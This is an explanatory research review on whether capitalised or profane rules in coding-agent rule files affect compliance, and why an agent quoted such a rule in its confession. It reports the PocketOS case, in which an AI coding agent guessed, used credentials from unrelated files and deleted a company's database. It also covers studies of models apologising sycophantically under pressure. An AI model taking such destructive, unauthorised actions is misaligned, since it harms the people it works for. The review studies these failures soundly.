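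Profane words lowered accuracy in six of the seven models. GPT-5-nano fell from 64.7% to 62.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 46.9%. Random words lowered accuracy more than profane ones in six of the seven models, with GPT-5-nano scoring 60.3% and Gemini 45.9%. Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls as words become more toxic, but for these models much of the drop seems to come from having an irrelevant word at the end of a question, whether or not that word is profane.

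The researchers did find an effect more specific to toxic language when they traced which internal features contributed to each answer in three small models. The features that responded to the added word became more active and more influential as the word became more toxic. Swearing may therefore affect a model's internal processing more than its effect on accuracy would suggest.

When the models could answer freely instead of in one token, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. This fits the pattern in the studies of tone, and free answers are also closer to how people use agents.

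None of these studies tested swearing used to emphasize a rule, as in "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!". Shimgekar and colleagues added unrelated profanities to questions. To measure the swear word's effect, an experimenter would have to give agents the rule with and without it and count how often they guess. Without that comparison, claims that swearing makes agents more or less obedient rest on anecdotes.

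### Wording and obedience

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on obedience. The researchers took 86 programming tasks from real projects that already had a rule file and added one rule at the end of the file. The rule required the agent to place the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. A program could check this automatically, and the agent needed no judgement to comply.

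The researchers wrote the rule in four styles. The direct version told the agent to add the comment. The explanatory version gave the same order and explained that an auditing system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function". The prohibitive version told the agent never to add or modify a function without the comment. Each agent attempted every task three times in each style, and a session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

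| Agent software and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a large difference to some agents. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions when the rule was a direct order, but in only 17.3% when it was a prohibition. Claude Opus 5 varied much less. It complied less often with the prohibition than with the direct order, but the difference was not significant. The two open-weight models rarely followed the rule in any style. Both ran only on qwen-code, so the cause could be the models or the way qwen-code presents the rule file.

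"Never" is a standard word for emphasis, so its poor result is surprising, but the wording of the test sentence may explain it. The sentence used a double negative to require an action, whereas most rules that begin with "never" prohibit one. An agent might misread "never add a function without the comment" and still understand that it must never force-push. Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one sentence for each style, so the differences may come from those sentences rather than the styles.

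The result for conditional rules is firmer. In all three combinations where style made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than either the direct version or the version with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first recognise that the condition applies. Their condition was easy to recognise, since an agent that edits a function has the edit in its context. A rule against guessing is harder to apply because the agent has to recognise that it is about to guess, and the PocketOS agent may have treated its belief about the staging volume as a fact. If so, capitals would not have helped, because they make the rule more prominent but don't make a guess easier to recognise.

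Besides using emphasis, a developer can make a rule prominent by putting it at the top of the file or cutting the text around it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested such choices with a similar rule about a marker comment in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly running Claude Sonnet 4.6. He varied the length of the rule file from 25 to 500 lines, placed the rule at five different positions, and put the instructions in one or more files. In some sessions, a second file forbade such comments.

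None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. The evidence of little or no effect is stronger for file length and contradiction than for position and the number of files, where McMillan only failed to find an effect. His study was likely to detect a change of 15 percentage points but could have missed a smaller one, particularly for file length. He did not vary capitals or the wording of the rule.

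Compliance did fall during a session. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds that it would include the comment. The decline appeared in two of the three longer tasks, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing his data, so it needs confirmation. If it is real, an agent can obey a rule early in its work and neglect it later, even though the rule's wording has not changed.

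Forceful wording has a clearer effect when instructions conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models conflicting requirements, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. Another version of the test added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt.

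The added sentence increased obedience in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With short instructions, the rate at which GPT-4o followed the system prompt rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, and Llama-70B's rose from 14.2% to 31.7%. Qwen's barely changed, from 10.1% to 11.8%. Even the best of these results was well below the 75% to 91% the models reached when they had a single requirement to follow and no conflict.

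The experiment is sometimes relevant to agents, because a user's request can conflict with a standing rule. However, the models are old, and the gains don't show that typographical emphasis works, because the added sentence also specified which requirement had priority, which the plain version did not. Adding a word such as "always" or "must" can also change what an instruction means, while putting it in capitals does not.

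Evidence from real projects suggests that whether agents follow a rule depends a great deal on its content. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of rule files and 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made under them, and wrote scripts to check whether the changes complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp divide between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The pattern differed by type of instruction and by agent. The study didn't test emphasis, but its findings leave less room for emphasis to make a difference, since capitals can do little for a rule that agents nearly always follow, and a rule they never follow may have a problem that capitals can't fix.

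None of these experiments compares a rule in capitals with the same rule in lower case. This is surprising, because Tsuchida and colleagues' set-up would need only a fifth version of the rule, with the same words in capitals.

### What AI companies advise and what they do

In its guide, Anthropic advises developers to tone down emphatic instructions about tools for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which it says respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Wording that developers once needed to make a model use a tool at all may now make it use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead of "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..."

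This advice implies that forceful wording affects the behaviour of the model that deleted PocketOS's database. However, Anthropic gives no measurements, and its example removes "CRITICAL" and "You MUST" together, so it's unclear how much the capitals contribute. The effect Anthropic describes is also too much action. A more forceful "Use this tool" can make an agent use the tool more often, but a rule against guessing requires the agent to stop and check, and Anthropic doesn't say whether emphasis is as effective for that kind of rule.

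Anthropic also recommends explaining the purpose of an instruction. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence explaining that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Anthropic argues that Claude can generalise from the explanation. Claude might, for example, also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce.

Tsuchida and colleagues' results give this advice mixed support. Adding a reason made no difference to Claude Opus 5, helped gpt-oss-120b, and was associated with a 22-point drop in Claude Sonnet 5. But their rule only required the agent to copy a fixed comment, so it had no need to generalise. Reasons may be more useful when a situation falls just outside a rule's wording, as in the PocketOS deletion, where the git rule did not mention storage volumes.

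In practice, developers seldom give reasons. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular software projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in about a quarter of them. Using language models to classify the text, he estimated that 74.0% of all directives came without a reason. He also estimated that 80.9% of the projects with such a file marked at least one rule as mandatory and 77.8% prohibited something, though most directives were plain commands with no special marking. A typical agent's file therefore has a few forceful rules among many ordinary ones, the kind of contrast that made single words stand out in Dillitzer and colleagues' test.

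AI companies often use capitals in their own system prompts. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, an article from the software company nilenso, collects examples from several coding agents. Claude Code's prompt says the model "must NEVER generate or guess URLs" unless it is confident that they will help with programming. The prompt for OpenAI's Codex CLI contains "NEVER try applypatch or apply-patch", a warning against two misspellings of a tool's name. Google's Gemini CLI has a whole sentence in capitals about avoiding excessive token use. The article suggests that such lines are added over time to fix particular failures, as Claude Code's git rules appear to have been. Their continued presence is weak evidence that capitals work, because a line can stay in a prompt for years without anyone testing whether the model still needs it.

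Even Anthropic's guide doesn't entirely follow its own advice. One of its sample prompts uses "DO NOT" for a rule about lists and tells the model to "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". The guide says a prompt's formatting can influence the answer's, and suggests removing markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists) from the prompt to get less of it in the answer. If the same is true of capitals and swearing, an emphatic rule file could affect how an agent writes even when it doesn't change what the agent does.

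## Why would an emphatic rule reappear word for word in the explanation?

To quote a rule, a model has to pick it out from the rest of the context and reproduce its exact wording. Four causes could contribute. Models have internal machinery for copying earlier text. Emphatic text stands out, so a model may draw on it more. The rule may simply be relevant, because it names the fault the user is asking about and a good answer would quote it even if it weren't emphatic. And training may have taught the model to respond to an accusation by accepting blame and citing the rule it broke.

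These causes can work together, but each on its own predicts a different result if one detail of the case changes.

| If this were the only cause | The same rule in plain lower case | An emphatic rule unrelated to the failure | A neutral question instead of an angry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Quoted just as exactly, once the answer has begun with its opening words | Quoted if the answer happens to begin with its opening words | No change |
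| Salience | Quoted less often | Quoted fairly often | No change |
| Relevance | Quoted as often | Not quoted | No change |
| Training | Quoted as often | Not quoted | Fewer apologies, and probably fewer quotations |

Training also predicts that models from different companies would answer differently when given the same context.

Researchers have studied copying, sycophancy and apology only separately, often in small models or ordinary conversations, so we are making an inference when we apply their findings to an agent's explanation of a failure.

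### How models copy text

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of copying, building on Anthropic's earlier work with tiny two-layer models. An induction head is an attention head that searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's activations.

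Suppose a rule file contains "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. As the model processes the file, the earlier head marks FUCKING as coming after NEVER, GUESS as coming after FUCKING, and the exclamation mark as coming after GUESS. When the model later writes NEVER in its answer, the induction head attends to the token marked as coming after NEVER, which is FUCKING, and makes it more likely to be the next word. After the model writes FUCKING, the same process makes GUESS more likely, and then the exclamation mark.

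Induction heads can copy any sequence, even if it is meaningless or rare. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by showing a model the same random tokens twice. A swear word that a commercial model would hardly ever produce unprompted is as easy to copy as any other word.

The procedure explains how the answer gets from NEVER to GUESS, but not why it begins with NEVER. If a file has several rules that start with NEVER, the induction head has several matches. In PocketOS's case, the git rule would have pulled the answer towards "run", so something else has to favour one rule over the other. Capitals may help a little, because an exact match for "NEVER" leads only to rules in capitals. However, Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads in large models also match text that is similar but not identical.

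The evidence is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Disabling the strongest head impaired copying, but disabling the other main component of the same layer, which does not use attention, had a comparable or larger effect. Induction heads therefore contribute to copying but do not fully account for it.

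*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that induction heads are important for copying. It tested models with a separate component for copying. On short random sequences, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the modified models had 4 and copied better. The new component apparently did work that induction heads normally do. The PocketOS agent's model is almost certainly far larger than any of these, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the principle stays the same.

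### Copying words and copying meaning

A model can also carry over what a rule means without its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and separate concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Models use the concept induction heads for tasks such as translation.

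The researchers tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters by disabling one type of head at a time. Without the concept heads, the models got worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were disabled instead, the models could no longer copy nonsense but did well on most of the other tasks. The split was less clear in one model, Pythia-6.9B.

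They then disabled 32 token-induction heads and asked models to copy whole sentences. The models paraphrased instead. Llama-2-7B turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, given a short piece of Python code, rewrote it as more compact code that did the same thing.

An explanation's wording may therefore hint at how the model produced it. A model can write "I should not have guessed" from the rule's meaning alone, but if it reproduces the capitals, the swear word and the exclamation mark, it is probably using the token route as well. This isn't certain, since Feucht and colleagues also found that models could copy lists of ordinary English words with either type of head disabled.

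*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes copy suppression, a mechanism that counteracts copying by reducing naive repetition of earlier text. Models routinely answer questions without reciting their system prompts, so copying mechanisms cannot by themselves explain why an agent recites a rule after a failure.

### How strong is the pull?

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested whether a model would follow an instruction or continue a conflicting pattern in the earlier text. A user told the model to answer every question with, for example, "USA". The researchers then inserted up to 50 turns in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and asked a new question. An answer of "EU" would mean that the model had continued the pattern instead of following the instruction.

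When the answer was a fixed word or sentence, the rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across the 13 models, averaged over different numbers of inserted turns. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, followed the instruction 49% of the time on these tasks and 67% of the time on tasks that required a full response, such as translating into Russian after a series of translations into French.

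Two follow-up tests on three of the models suggested that varied answers helped them resist the pattern. The models easily fell into the pattern when they had to classify each question with a single word, even though they had to read the question to do so. They resisted better when they wrote a few sentences of facts about a set topic. Camassa and Shiller think that induction heads dominate when an answer has the same short form as the pattern, but they did not examine the heads directly.

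With reasoning switched on, Hermes-4 70B followed the fixed-answer instructions 68% of the time, up from 2% without it. In some cases, it still worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

An agent explaining a failure is in a different situation from the model in this experiment. Repetition led the model to copy, whereas a rule file usually states a rule once. Unlike a rule, the inserted text also looked like the model's own earlier answers. A confession is several sentences of varied prose, and the tendency to copy had less effect on answers of that kind. This tendency therefore seems more likely to help an agent finish quoting a rule than to make it start. It could grow stronger if a user keeps complaining, because an agent that has already quoted the rule in one apology can then imitate its own answer.

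The content of the text also matters. Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of the time when the sentence said the opposite. Training had apparently made some sentences much easier to keep repeating than others, and it probably favours a rule against guessing.

### Why an answer might open with a quotation

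Some models begin their answers by repeating the prompt. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) studies this habit in small models trained to follow instructions, and counts a full echo only when the answer begins with the entire prompt. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) reports that reasoning models often restate a question before solving it. The paper also found that this repetition redirected attention to the important parts of the question, and that encouraging it improved results on several mathematics benchmarks.

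Quoting a rule at the top of the answer could help an agent in a similar way, by giving it a recent copy to compare its conduct with. The PocketOS answer has this structure, since the agent built its admission around the line it quoted. But the models in these two studies repeated the prompt or question they had just received, whereas a rule file may be thousands of words back.

The model may reach that far back because emphasis makes the rule salient. Capitals drew extra attention in most of the small models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, though hardly at all in the two reasoning models. If the effect also occurs when a large model begins an answer, an emphatic rule is more likely than a plain one to supply the first words. Once the copying has begun, emphasis should matter much less, because an induction head attends to text that matches what came before, whether or not it is in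 capitals.

Relevance alone could explain why an agent repeats an emphatic rule, without any effect from the emphasis. The user wants to know what went wrong, and the most direct answer may be to quote the rule the agent broke. The evaluation prompt in *The Instruction Gap* (2026), for example, tells a model to check another model's answer against a set of rules, list each broken rule as a description or "direct quote", and give the reason for the violation. A model that has learned to write such reports would quote rules without emphasis just as readily. Quoting a rule word for word also helps the user find it in the file.

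Under the same prompt, the evaluator must leave out rules that do not apply to the case. By that standard, the PocketOS agent's use of the git rule is debatable, because the rule applied only by analogy. If the agent was choosing rules for their relevance, it either used a loose standard or had no closer rule to quote.

Relevance explains which rule a model cites better than it explains why the model repeats the exact wording. "I was told not to guess, and I guessed" gives the user nearly the same information as the profane quotation. The tendency to quote exactly could come from the model's mechanisms for copying text, or from training on text in which people quote the rules they discuss.

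### Do models learn to confess?

A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then is trained on example answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. A simple explanation for the confessions is that people like contrite answers, so preference training rewards them.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and apologised. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that expressed sympathy and one that explained the cause of the mistake. They generally preferred the explanation, although sympathy did better after a biased answer and there was no clear favourite after an invented citation.

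Ashktorab and colleagues took their types of apology from the philosopher Nick Smith, whose twelve features of a full apology include establishing the facts, accepting responsibility and identifying the moral principle that makes the act wrong. The PocketOS answer does all three if a rule counts as a principle. Human apologies in a model's training data would often take this form, and quoting the broken rule is an easy way to supply the principle. But the researchers did not test apologies that quoted rules. If companies trained models on preferences like those of the participants, the models would mainly learn to offer a cause, and the participants had no way to check whether the cause was true.

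Automated ratings can introduce their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human judgements with those of four reward models, which score answers during preference training, and with those of language models used as evaluators. The evaluators favoured sycophantic answers, which flatter users and agree with them, more than people did. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences meant to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model rewarded sycophancy even though those principles discourage it.

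However, most of the habit may not come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In SmolLM3, one of the three models, the score for flattering or protecting users' self-image rose from 41.2% to 76.6% during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2%.

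If models learn to confess in a similar way, they may do so largely by imitating examples, without anyone rewarding self-blame. This goes beyond the evidence, since Yang and colleagues measured agreement and flattery, and nobody has traced apologies for broken rules through training in the same way.

### Apologies without fault

A model may apologise because the user is displeased, whether or not it has done anything wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues challenged answers from 14 models, including Opus 4.6, and analysed 32,340 replies. The challenges ranged from mild doubts to "That's completely false."

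About a third of the replies contained an apology. The share rose from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones, although the content of the criticism was the same. In 58.7% of the replies with an apology, the model kept its original claim. When a user said its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed wrong, one model agreed, apologised and gave the same date again.

On questions of fact, about 96% of the models' original answers were correct, so they had little to apologise for. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that the apologies serve mainly to smooth over the disagreement. The PocketOS agent had done real damage, so an apology was appropriate. But if models apologise more whenever users push harder, its apology is weak evidence about what caused the failure.

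Severe self-criticism is a different habit, and it varies far more between models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models questions and puzzles, some of them unsolvable, and rejected their answers several times. Another model scored the replies for frustration, despair and self-deprecation. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B reached a high level of distress. Google's Gemini models also criticised themselves heavily, using words such as "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". In every other family, including Claude, fewer than 1% of replies reached that level of distress.

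The difference seems to come from the later stages of training. Before them, Gemma and two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed similar amounts of distress. The later stages increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's share of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3% by training it on only 280 pairs of example answers.

These results make it harder to attribute the PocketOS confession to a general tendency in Claude to berate itself. However, Soligo and colleagues did not test agents that had broken a rule, and telling a model that its puzzle answer is wrong is a milder reproach than asking it about a deleted database. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, has described a milder tendency, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*. She said that newer Claude models can fall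 into "criticism spirals", in which they expect negative feedback and become too cautious. This is an informed observer's impression, and it is more about caution than about confessing to mistakes.

### What the PocketOS answer can and cannot separate

HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reproduces two rules that the agent quoted. The second, about git, begins with NEVER in capitals but continues in ordinary type and contains no profanity, so a rule did not need swearing for the agent to quote it. Both rules have capitals, so the case cannot show whether capitals were necessary. The Replit agent's directive, printed in ordinary type, is weak evidence that they were not.

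The order of the quotations is only weak evidence for salience. Salience could explain why the profane line came first, but so could relevance, since that line was the more relevant of the two. If Crane's question contained the line, it was also the most recent, which could explain the order too.

The agent's quotation of the git rule weakly suggests copying, because it includes the rule's bracketed examples, which have nothing to do with deleting a storage volume. An agent choosing words only for their relevance could have stopped before the brackets, while an induction head would continue to the end of the sentence. But people often quote rules in full too. Induction heads also copy only from the context, so if the rule was not there and the model remembered it from training, some other mechanism produced the quotation.

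HotHardware writes that the agent "exclaimed" the line about guessing, which makes it sound like an outburst. If the agent was quoting a rule, the capitals and swearing reflect the temper of whoever wrote the rule. Capitals alone would not prove that the line was copied, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "FORBIDDEN!" during otherwise calm work on one of Soligo and colleagues' puzzles. A complete profane command that the agent then applies to its own conduct looks much more like copied text.

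The answer cannot show how much training contributed. A contrite tone is consistent with both a learned habit of apology and an honest compliance report on a serious failure. Telling these apart would require answers from several models given the same context, or from the same model asked in a neutral tone.

The rules that the agent left out would be as informative as the two it quoted. If PocketOS's files contained other rules in capitals that had nothing to do with the deletion, the agent's failure to quote them would suggest that salience wasn't the only cause. If the files contained a plainly worded rule against using credentials from unrelated files, the failure to quote it would count against relevance, since that rule would have fitted the failure better than the one about git. Even with the unpublished files, one answer would be weaker evidence than running the agent again with the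 same rules in lower case.

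## What do human echolalia, priming and self-explanation suggest?

People also repeat words they have heard and give wrong reasons for what they did. Psychologists have studied both habits in controlled experiments. Nobody seems to have run such experiments on agents that recite their rules. The human findings can suggest what to look for in a model, but they can't show that a model works the same way, because a person and a model may produce the same sentence by very different means. The comparison is useful mainly if it leads to a testable prediction.

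### Echolalia

Echolalia is the repetition of previously heard speech. It is common in toddlers learning to talk and in autistic people, and also occurs in people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective* (McFayden, Kennison and Bowers, 2022) distinguishes immediate echolalia, which follows within a few seconds, from delayed echolalia, which can come anywhere from two conversational turns to days later. Either kind can be exact or mitigated (shortened or slightly altered). If a parent asks "Do you want some juice?" and the child answers "want some juice", the echo is immediate and mitigated.

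In these terms, the PocketOS agent's profane line looks like a delayed, exact echo if it came from a rule file, and an immediate one if Crane typed it in his question.

The psychiatrist Leo Kanner wrote in his 1943 paper on autism that the children he saw "seemed to be parroting" things they had heard, according to Cohn et al. (2023) in *Echolalia as defined by parent communication partners*. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* quotes him as calling such speech "semantically and conversationally valueless". For decades, many researchers agreed and therapists tried to reduce echolalia, although few people had systematically studied how autistic children used it in conversation.

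In *Echolalia Articles*, the speech-language pathologist Barry Prizant describes how his doctoral research challenged that view. He filmed autistic children in everyday activities, and in 1981 he and Judith Duchan published an analysis of about a thousand immediate echoes from four of them. They used the child's behaviour and the surrounding events to judge the purpose of each echo. The children used some echoes to take a turn in the conversation, say yes or make a request, and others seemed to help them rehearse an answer. In 1984 Prizant and Patrick Rydell applied the same approach to delayed echoes, which children also used to protest, call someone or give information.

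The field has mostly moved in this direction. In her 2015 review for speech-language pathologists, Lillian Stiegler still found considerable disagreement about how to define echolalia and respond to it. *A novel method for examining autistic children's comprehension of individual words* cites estimates that 25% to 91% of autistic children use it, a range so wide that the studies almost certainly counted different things. Gladfelter, who reviewed approaches to therapy, notes that autistic self-advocates and recent researchers describe echolalia as meaningful communication or a help with self-regulation.

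For *Functional echolalia in autism speech*, Xie, Pascual and Oakley (2023) showed eight autistic boys in China pictures of familiar people and objects and asked what each one was and did. The boys often answered with a phrase associated with the picture, such as "Happy birthday!" for a cake. One described a firefighter's job by acting out a rescue from a cartoon, with different voices for the family and the crew. Only two echoes had no apparent function. Xie and colleagues chose boys who echoed and talked a good deal, and relied partly on parents to interpret the answers, so the study is better evidence that echolalia can serve a function than of how often it does.

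No known study has measured whether autistic people repeat emotional phrases more often than neutral ones. A popular idea holds that delayed echoes tend to come from emotionally charged moments, which, if true, would make them similar to an agent's repetition of a swear word. The cartoon rescue seems to fit this idea, but the researchers had just asked the boy about a firefighter, so he may have chosen the scene because it was relevant. Other echoes were as bland as "Make a call to Mommy".

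Echolalia suggests that an agent's word-for-word repetition can carry meaning. A child who says "Happy birthday!" to refer to a cake has identified the cake, and an agent that quotes a rule against guessing may likewise have identified its mistake. If the parallel holds, we would expect agents to quote mostly rules that fit the failure, as we would if relevance were the main cause of the repetition.

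Echolalia differs substantially from an agent's repetition. Prizant argues that many autistic children learn language through whole phrases, whereas a model is already fluent when it reads its first rule file. A child may remember a phrase for days, while an agent usually has the rule in its context when it answers. Researchers can also infer what a child means from gestures, tone of voice and what the child does next. An agent's written apology offers little of this evidence, so it is much harder to establish what the agent means to communicate, if anything. The two are similar only in the repetition, and we can't infer anything about an autistic person's understanding from a model's.

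### Priming in people

In priming, encountering a word or sentence makes the same or related language easier to process, or more likely to be used, often without the person noticing.

In semantic priming, the meaning of one word affects how people respond to another. David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt (1971) showed people pairs of letter strings and asked whether both were real words. People responded faster to related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than to unrelated ones, such as "nurse" and "butter".

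Lexical priming, often called repetition priming, comes from an earlier encounter with the same word. Don Scarborough and colleagues (1977) found that people recognised a word faster the second time they saw it, even when other words came in between.

Structural priming affects grammar. When Kathryn Bock (1986) had people repeat a sentence aloud and then describe an unrelated picture, they tended to reuse the sentence's structure. After "The woman gave the man the book", for example, a person is more likely to say "The boy is handing the singer a guitar" than "The boy is handing a guitar to the singer".

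Researchers have repeatedly reproduced two of these three effects, and *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) describes the third, structural priming, as well attested in both speaking and comprehension.

Behavioural priming has a much worse replication record. John Bargh and colleagues (1996) reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with automatic timing, they found no effect. In a second experiment, students walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. Several other well-known behavioural priming findings have also failed to replicate.

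Human priming research has reliable findings about how words affect the words people recognise and use, but its findings about how words change what people do next are doubtful. By analogy, a rule's wording could plausibly shape the wording of an agent's later answer. The research gives much less support to the idea that an angry word in a rule file makes the agent act more carefully.

### Priming in language models

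Models also reuse sentence structures. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, completed pairs of sentences in a task based on a human experiment. Both tended to complete the second sentence with the same structure as the first, and, as in people, the effect was stronger when the two sentences had the same verb.

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven base models a complete sentence and the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the". Base models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. All seven completed the second sentence with the first one's structure more often than they did after a neutral sentence or no sentence, even when the two sentences were unrelated in meaning.

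Completions that reused the structure also repeated more of the first sentence's words. When the second sentence was about a person from the first, Phi-2's completions scored 10.1 on a standard measure of overlapping word sequences if they reused the structure, and 5.1 if they didn't. Pucci and colleagues only compared finished completions, so they can't tell whether repeating the structure led to repeating the words or the reverse.

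In people, rare structures often prime more strongly than common ones. Pucci and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, where the rarer of two structures had the larger relative increase, although the common one gained more in absolute terms. Commercial models rarely swear, so if this pattern extends from grammar to vocabulary, a swear word in a rule could multiply the chance that an agent swears in its answer, but that chance might still be small.

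However, agents run on models that have been through further training, which seems to weaken priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on classifying nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other nouns between appearances. By the fourth appearance, the seven base models favoured the correct answer much more strongly, regardless of the gap. The eight models trained to follow instructions generally improved less, and in most of them the benefit shrank as the gap grew. Repetition made two of the eight perform worse.

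Much of the base models' improvement may have come from reusing earlier answers, which remained in the context. A model that had seen "tiger" followed by "living" could repeat the label without classifying the tiger again. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit, and repetition hurt most of the instruction-trained models.

People who did the same kind of task benefited every time. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds on the first appearance of a word to 539 on the fourth. In another task, people who could fill a gap in a sentence with any word that fitted chose the target word 11.2% of the time if they had not seen it before, 28.4% after seeing it once and 41.7% after three times. The benefit faded with distance, as in the instruction-trained models, but never became a disadvantage.

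Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. This reduced the benefit from 6.89 to 2.62 on their scale in the base version of Llama 3, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the instruction-trained version. The copying circuits that help a model finish a quotation may therefore have less influence on an instruction-trained model's answers than experiments on base models suggest.

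These results make it less likely that agents recite a rule just because they have read it. If agents behave like the instruction-trained models, they should repeat a line more readily when the user has just typed it in a complaint than when it's in a rule file thousands of words earlier. But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, the longest gap was 15 short items, and the task was to classify words, not explain an action.

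### Naming what a rule forbids

A rule against guessing has to mention guessing, and psychologists have found that forbidding a thought can backfire. Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked people not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. People kept ringing the bell, and when the researchers later told them to think of the bear, they did so more often than people told to think of it from the start.

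*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for a similar effect. Each prompt told the model not to mention a word, then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, and how long this lasted depended on the model and the text in between. GPT-OSS-20B, the most recent of the large models, showed little effect or the opposite.

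Mann and colleagues compared these results with those from prompts that had no prohibition, or from a point long after the prohibition. Neither comparison can show whether the forbidden word became more likely because the prompt forbade it or only because the prompt mentioned it. An instruction to use the word might have made it even more likely.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then compared prompts that forbade a concept, simply mentioned it or left it out. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than an absent one. But at the last token of the prompt, the signal from a forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while a mentioned concept remained easy to detect. When they averaged over the whole prompt, the gap between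 forbidden and mentioned concepts was smaller.

A rule against guessing may therefore keep the concept of guessing available to the model, but there's little evidence that it does so more than an ordinary sentence about guessing would. The white bear comparison helps explain why a forbidden word could reappear, but not why an agent would quote the whole rule. These experiments also don't test whether telling an agent not to guess makes it guess more.

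### Taboo and emotional words

In many experiments, people remember swear words better than neutral words. Donald MacKay and colleagues (2004) showed people taboo and neutral words in coloured type and asked them to name the colours. People were slower when the word was taboo, which suggests that it distracted them. In a surprise memory test, they recalled more taboo words than neutral ones.

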